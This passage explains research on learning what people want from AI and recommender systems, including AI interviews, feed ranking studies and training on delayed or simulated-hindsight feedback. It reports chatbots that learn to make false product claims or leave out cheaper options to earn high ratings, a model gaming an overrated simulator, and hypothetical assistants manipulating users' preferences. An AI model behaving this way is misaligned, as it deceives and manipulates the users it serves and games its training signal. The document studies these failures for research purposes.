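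No question is perfectly neutral. "Which do you prefer?" leaves raters to choose their own standard, and they may choose different ones. A developer can reasonably ask which answer is more accurate, as long as they don't treat the replies as evidence of which answer people would rather receive. Also asking some raters which answer they prefer would help show how much the wording changes the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels under different standards, since each set contains information the others lack.

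### Systems that ask the person

Written instructions require people to think of everything in advance, while a system that asks questions can bring up cases they have overlooked. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced a general method for this using GPT-4 and tested it with 388 people on three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

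GPT-4 questioned some participants for five minutes each, using invented examples, yes-or-no questions or open-ended questions. Other participants wrote instructions or, in the task about articles, labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each participant's answers to new cases. Its questions led to better predictions than written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than instructions in all three tasks, though the difference was not significant in the moral task. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

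The email task shows why instructions can fail. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu", which they probably hadn't thought of when writing the rule. Predictions based on people's written rules were slightly worse than predictions made without any information about those people.

Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the AI had changed people's preferences. The share of people who said yes to each test case was about the same whether they had answered questions or written instructions. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but the questions could still have pushed some people towards yes and others towards no without changing the averages.

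#### Which question to ask next

A language model can ask a sensible question that adds little to what it already knows. Nearly every traveller dislikes a twenty-hour layover, so asking about it is a waste of time. Asking whether she would pay $100 to save three hours is more useful because people differ. Statisticians measure the expected value of a question as

Information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the person's preferences).

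H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and about 0.29 bits when the system already gives one answer a 95% probability. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even with exact knowledge of the person's preferences. If someone has no view and would answer at random, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero. A system that chose questions only by how uncertain the answers were would keep asking such questions.

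*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines this approach with a language model in a system called OPEN. Its comparison questions led to better predictions of people's preferences than questions chosen by a language model alone. But when a language model made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. A sensible design might therefore start with a broad question about what the person is trying to do, then use comparisons to settle specific trade-offs.

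#### An interview about a social media feed

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested AI interviews on 400 people who wanted a custom feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first described the feed in their own words. An AI then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, topics and qualities such as tone. The other half wrote a second description after reading a list of similar things to consider. All participants then rated the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds, without being told which was which.

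| Second method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written description with a list of things to consider | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped most when people had left out something important. One person asked for news about "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. Another wanted sports news but got a feed full of soccer until the interviewer learned that they followed American football, baseball, basketball and mixed martial arts. The list of things to consider produced no significant improvement, which suggests that people need specific questions about their own case.

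Interviews can also make a request too narrow. Some people found the new feed repetitive, and one Star Wars fan got fewer posts about it after the interview added other requirements. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could lead people to ask for posts that didn't exist. Showing people sample results during the interview would probably reduce this problem.

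People who had been interviewed also rated the feed from their first description lower than people in the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made them think harder about what they wanted. It may have revealed dissatisfaction they would have felt anyway, or created it by making them fussier. People gave all their ratings immediately after the feeds appeared, so we can't tell which feed they would have preferred after a month of use.

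### Where statements are better than behaviour

In the lottery experiment, people saw the options side by side and had money at stake. Much of the behaviour that online platforms record is less deliberate. Many social media feeds use engagement ranking, which first shows users the posts that a model predicts they will like, reply to, share or linger over. A user may linger over a post because it infuriates them.

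Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what 806 Twitter users said they wanted. Each person said whether they wanted to see tweets like the first ten in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The researchers call these answers "stated preferences", although they are judgements of particular tweets rather than general statements like a list of ideals for a partner.

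Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher (0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the political ones lower (0.18). The ranked feed contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Milli and colleagues also report that, in Twitter's own tests, engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, a system that learned only from how people used the site would move away from what they said they wanted.

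The researchers then sorted each person's tweets by that person's own answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. However, the reduction was mostly in tweets from political opponents and hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely want a feed that has bad effects on others. When the researchers ranked less hostile tweets above others with the same rating, hostility fell sharply and the feed didn't become more one-sided. Nobody used either feed, so the study doesn't show how satisfied people would have been with them.

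#### Some behaviour fits people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked at different kinds of behaviour separately. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how important values such as tradition and caring for others were to them. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The table shows how well people's ranking of values correlated with the values in each kind of post.

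| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the person follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the person reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People followed, liked and reposted accounts and posts that broadly fitted their stated values, but the posts they replied to did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If arguing explains the mismatch, a platform could serve people better by giving replies less weight, without asking users anything.

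The evidence about replies is limited, though, because only about 65 were recorded (6.8% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people). In a repeat of the study, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values but slightly matched Republicans' values.

A person's values may also be a poor guide to what they want to read. Someone who cares about protecting nature may use X only to follow football. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which 141 people tried to tell which of two feeds reflected one of their most important values. This tested whether they could recognise the value in a feed, not whether they would enjoy the feed.

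#### Putting answers into the ranking

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) note in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that people can't rate every post they see, and that it is hard to generalise from the few they do rate. A platform can partly get round the first problem by asking a small sample of users and training a model to predict everyone else's answers.

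Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos. Facebook asked randomly chosen users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Users agreed with only 48% of the matches identified by Facebook's earlier rules. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63%. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking produced 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.8% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement.

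So asking people what they want doesn't have to reduce how much they use a product. But Meta judged the change by the same survey question it had used for training, and by how much people used the app. Neither measure shows whether users were later glad they had spent that time watching.

The wording of the survey also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), another study from Meta, compared three questions: whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question got between 58,000 and 77,000 answers. The question about returning best predicted whether people came back the next day. That makes it useful to a company that wants more visits, but it measures wanting more than it measures liking. Answers to it correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether videos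 were worth people's time, so feeds built on the two questions could differ noticeably.

Abandoning engagement ranking isn't enough to please users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives, such as promoting posts that showed compassion and curiosity, or adding news from reliable sources. They recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two main US parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. This shows that a feed designed around other people's idea of what is good may satisfy users less. It isn't evidence against asking users what they want, because none of the five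 rankings followed each user's stated preferences.

### Combining the channels

When people have several ways to express their preferences, they seem to use them for different purposes. In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed. They used broad settings to choose the feed's general direction, reactions to individual posts to refine it, and filters to remove things. Their experience depended less on the number of controls than on whether they could check and correct the result. Ten people are too few to establish how most users behave, but it makes sense to use different controls for these purposes.

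Instructions are better for firm limits and for situations that have never come up, because past behaviour contains little or no information about them. Considered choices are better for trade-offs that people find hard to put into words, as long as future choices will resemble past ones. Comments work well for specific faults that people notice only once they see a result, such as an answer that is too long. Questions are most useful when a mistake would be expensive or irreversible, so the agent in Melbourne should have asked about the layover before it bought the ticket.

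| Channel | What it captures | What it misses | Sign of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered choices | Trade-offs that people find hard to put into words | Situations unlike past ones, and whether people were glad of what they chose | Predictions get worse when the options change | 74% of new lottery choices predicted, against 71% from instructions (Ellis and Huang) |
| Quick reactions, such as replies and viewing time | What holds attention or provokes a response | Whether people wanted to see it | Use rises while ratings fall | Engagement ranking chose political tweets that users rated 0.18 standard deviations lower (Milli and colleagues) |
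| Written instructions | Firm limits, goals and wishes about new situations | Exceptions and details that people don't think of | People accept results that break their own rules | Rules for email addresses made predictions slightly worse (Li and colleagues) |
| Comments on results | Specific faults, such as excessive length | The views of people who don't comment | The same complaint returns after a change | Requests for shorter answers went with a smaller bonus for length in PRISM |
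| Questions from the system | Overlooked cases and unclear terms | Anything the system doesn't ask about | Results become repetitive, or answers follow the wording | 48% preferred the feed from an interview and 29% the one from their own description (Popowski and colleagues) |
| Survey ratings of single items | A judgement of one particular result | Later consequences and effects on other people | Survey scores rise but other measures of satisfaction don't | 5.4% more high ratings and 6.8% fewer low ones for short videos (Meta) |

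## Asking after the consequences are known

Suppose a developer shows many people two answers to a request for advice. Answer A is optimistic, and answer B is frank about the risks. When asked immediately, 70% prefer A. The logistic choice formula turns a share *p* into a utility difference of ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], so the reward model learns a difference of ln(7/3), or about +0.85, in favour of A. The developer asks again after people have acted on the advice, and only 40% prefer A. The difference is now ln(4/6), or about −0.41, so training would favour the frank answer.

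Collecting more immediate labels can't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of people's first impressions more precise. With 100 immediate labels, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, and with 10,000 it runs from 0.80 to 0.89.

### Simulating the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025; final version 2026) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), in which people give feedback after seeing a simulated outcome.

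Their argument starts from the fact that much of the value of advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it. A person who rates the advice at once has to predict this, and the prediction rests partly on what the AI has just said. Training on such ratings therefore rewards answers that raise people's expectations, whether or not the expectations are correct. Liang and colleagues compare two quantities:

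Foresight value = average utility over the outcomes the user expects after the conversation

Hindsight value = average utility over the outcomes a simulator predicts for the user's action

An AI can raise the first by exaggerating. It can't raise the second that way if the simulator never sees the conversation.

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant and course advice. In one shopping example, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Only the chatbot can see the full product details. True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

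| Television | Price | Resolution | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1, if unspecified counts as missing |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

For each training example, a language model played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two stores and decided what to buy. In the hindsight version, the simulator then revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The simulated customer then said which store had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice and used them to train small Llama models with two methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) fits a reward model to the comparisons, then adjusts the chatbot in small steps towards new answers that score well. DPO trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly.

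The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Simulated customers gave high ratings to chatbots trained on immediate feedback, but would have been better off buying nothing. In the television example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C. Training with hindsight still produced an average utility of only 0.18, far below the maximum of 1.

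The effects also extended beyond shopping. On the TrustLLM trustworthiness tests, the original Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44 on questions about false or invented information. Its accuracy was 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### The user study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and assigned each person one of ten shopping scenarios and one of two chatbots, both trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and then asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

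| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared only the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, and might have released the worse one.

The study gives good evidence that people revise their ratings when they discover a false claim. It doesn't measure realised satisfaction, because nobody received a television and the researchers had told participants what to want. The replies were also written in advance, so the comparison depends on ten scenarios. The tiny p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the second rating) are based on the assumption that the 200 people are independent, and they provide little information about how much the result would vary with other conversations.

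### Does the simulated outcome have to be accurate?

According to Liang and colleagues, training will not reward the AI for misleading people, even if the simulator is wrong, as long as the AI's words affect the simulated outcome only through what the user decides to do. Developers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. A false claim that television B has 8K resolution may then persuade the customer to buy it, but the claim can't change how the simulator predicts that purchase will turn out.

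An experiment with a weaker simulator supports the claim. When Llama-2-7B, the model being trained, also simulated the outcomes, true utility after PPO was 0.12. This is slightly below the 0.18 achieved with a simulator ten times as large, but far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

The condition fails if the simulator is given the conversation and treats the AI's claims as true. Even when it holds, some prediction errors still do harm. Suppose the simulator predicts that 80% of people who buy brand X will be happy, when the true figure is 30%, and correctly predicts 60% for brand Y. The AI's words can't change either prediction, but training will still reward the AI for getting people to buy X, which it could do by making a false claim about X. So the simulator needs to rank the user's options roughly correctly, even if it isn't accurate about every outcome. This is easy when the outcome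 is whether a television has 8K resolution, and much harder when it is whether someone will enjoy a new career.

For some tasks, such as writing a business plan, the outcome depends on what the AI wrote, so the simulator has to read it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) trained a model on another such task, proposing improvements to the training of other models. The simulator, GPT-6 Sol, predicted how well each proposal would work. At first, it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of training, this had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing, because the model had learned to write proposals that the simulator overrated.

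Regular checks against real outcomes largely prevented this. In another version, Lin and colleagues periodically ran the proposals that the simulator rated highest and gave the simulator the results. Its final accuracy was 61%. Checking the highest-rated proposals also led to better final proposals than checking a random selection. A developer of an AI assistant could similarly follow up with real users who received the kinds of answers that the simulator rates highest.

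The simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues assume that each period counts only γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the simulation stops after N periods, the periods it leaves out can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in total utility. With N = 20, this limit is 11% if γ is 0.9, but 81% if γ is 0.99. A short simulation may therefore be enough for a restaurant recommendation but not for advice about a pension.

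### Asking real people later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected delayed feedback from real users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations on topics such as travel, shopping and homework. If they later opened an email on the same topic with similar wording, the extension showed them the old answer and prompted them for a new rating. In two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations. Participants gave both ratings for 71 of them, an average of 44 hours apart.

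Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases, and in 32 of those it fell. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. But the study had only eight participants, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. Of the five measures, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and that change would not be significant after correcting for five tests. The surveys may also have changed people's judgements, since one participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of the AI's praise.

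Participants received between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 for each pair of ratings. Longer contact costs more. Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial cost about $56 per person who completed it, based on the pay rates and session lengths they report. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of Character.AI about a year apart, paid $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second.

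Drop-out can undo the benefit of waiting. In the opening example, 40% of people preferred A after acting on the advice. If 30% of them answer the later survey but only 10% of those who prefer B do, A will win 67% of the recorded answers. The reward model will then learn a difference of +0.69, which again has the wrong sign. Losses on this scale are realistic, since the 28-day ChatGPT study analysed fewer than half of the people who enrolled. Developers can pay people to respond, or try especially hard to reach a random sample of those who didn't and check whether their answers differ.

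It is hard to trace an outcome to one response. An email about a trip doesn't show that someone followed the AI's travel advice, or that the advice made the trip better. People's lives also change for other reasons. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot for people going through a breakup. Users' distress had fallen by 9.8 points after a month, but it had also fallen by 7.3 points in the control group. Without that group, the chatbot's estimated effect would have been almost four times as large.

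*RELACE* (2026) describes a way to divide credit for an AI agent's final result among its individual actions. It compares how likely the model is to take the same action with and without the final outcome in its prompt. This works when a computer has recorded every step and the result, but such a record rarely exists for a user's life after a conversation.

It is usually more practical to compare whole versions of an AI by randomly assigning users to them and surveying everyone later, but this requires many people. If later satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and one version raises the average by 0.1 points, a study needs about 2,300 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

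#### What recommender systems have tried

Designers of recommender systems have more experience with slow outcomes. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender whose target was how much people listened to a show over 60 days. A system that waits 60 days to learn about each show keeps recommending poor ones in the meantime. This one therefore used early listening to estimate the 60-day result and updated the estimate as more data arrived. In a live test, it recommended fewer of the shows that people soon abandoned than a version that waited for the full result. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) had also found in simulations that the method did better than relying on activity up to the second day.

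An AI developer could likewise use early signs, such as whether a user came back to correct an answer, to predict how the user will respond to a later survey. But the outcome predicted in the podcast study was continued listening, which may be a better measure of wanting than of liking.

Studies of short-video platforms have the same weakness. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that training on users' questionnaire answers raised both their survey ratings and their viewing time. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports further gains in "user satisfaction metrics", but these were retention, viewing time and actions such as likes. Both tests lasted seven days, so neither shows whether people were later glad they had spent the time.

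Evidence over longer periods is scarce. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) found little or no published research on how users' experience of recommender systems changes over time. The researchers regularly survey readers of their own news recommender and were considering whether they would have to pay people to answer.

### Later judgements can be wrong too

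*RLHS* says in an earlier version of its abstract that "simply delaying human feedback" reduces misalignment. But some people never discover that the advice was bad, such as the users whose conspiracy theories an AI had confirmed. Others may regret following advice without telling the AI. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation, and they suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time.

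People also rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one shopping scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and the simulated outcome confirmed that it had adjustable racks. Training with hindsight discouraged the chatbot from making false claims about the chosen product, but not from leaving out a better one. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that addresses this problem by telling the customer about all the options. A survey of real users could do the same by showing them the alternatives before asking for a rating.

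#### Luck

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was mostly luck, a tendency called outcome bias. Someone who bought travel insurance and never needed it may rate the advice to buy it as poor. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their participants' later ratings reflect better judgement or the related hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was obvious all along.

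Good and bad luck partly cancel out over many users, but preference labels handle rare disasters badly. Suppose an investment tip earns $1,000 in 99% of cases and loses $200,000 in the rest. On average, it loses about $1,000, but 99% of people will later prefer it to advice to do nothing, and the reward model will learn to score the tip ln 99, or about 4.6, higher. Collecting more labels won't help, because each label records which advice the user preferred but not by how much.

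Asking people how much they gained or lost would help, as long as the survey reaches enough of the few who lost. Simulation has an advantage here because developers can show evaluators the whole range of outcomes before they judge the advice. Developers can also ask separately whether the advice was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time.

#### Getting used to the result

People adapt to what they have, as couples do when they revise their ideals. A high rating after six months may therefore mean that an assistant is good or that its users have stopped expecting anything better. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's sense of closeness to an AI and their ratings of its usefulness both depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

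Comparing people randomly assigned to different versions of an AI cancels out any adaptation common to all the versions. It can't show whether people would be better off without the AI. Testing that requires a group that doesn't use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants stopped using AI assistants for two weeks. The outcomes included loneliness and time spent with others.

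#### Changing the person

The most serious objection is that an AI could raise later satisfaction by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health, if that were easier than helping her eat healthily. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

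In another of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores each one at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and scores each further one at +100. If the AI does nothing, the score is 0. If it shows him three, the total depends on whether you use his judgement from before or after he became a believer.

| Whose judgement counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
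| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

Asking people only at the end gives the AI the strongest incentive to change what they want. Waiting longer doesn't reliably solve this. It can reveal harm that builds up slowly, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait, but it also gives the AI more time to change people and to benefit from the change.

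RLHS doesn't answer this objection. Its theory assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, and its simulated customers had a written requirement that the chatbot couldn't change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible training targets, including three that offer some protection.

| Judge the AI by | Problem |
|---|---|
| What the person wanted at the start | It can lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown |
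| What the person would have wanted without the AI | It gives no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway |
| Every set of preferences the person might have, accepting only behaviour that all of them rate at least as highly as doing nothing | The AI may have to do nothing at all |

Under the third rule, the AI would never show Bob a conspiracy theory. But it might also be unable to help someone change through therapy or education if their earlier self would have objected. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight targets either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no fully satisfactory choice.

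A developer can still detect some of these cases by having the assistant record the user's goal before giving advice. The later survey would then ask whether the advice served that goal and, separately, how satisfied the user is now. Alice would report that she is satisfied but no longer eats healthily. The developer couldn't tell from her answers whether she had sensibly changed her mind or the assistant had talked her out of her goal, but would know to find out before using her satisfaction as a training label.
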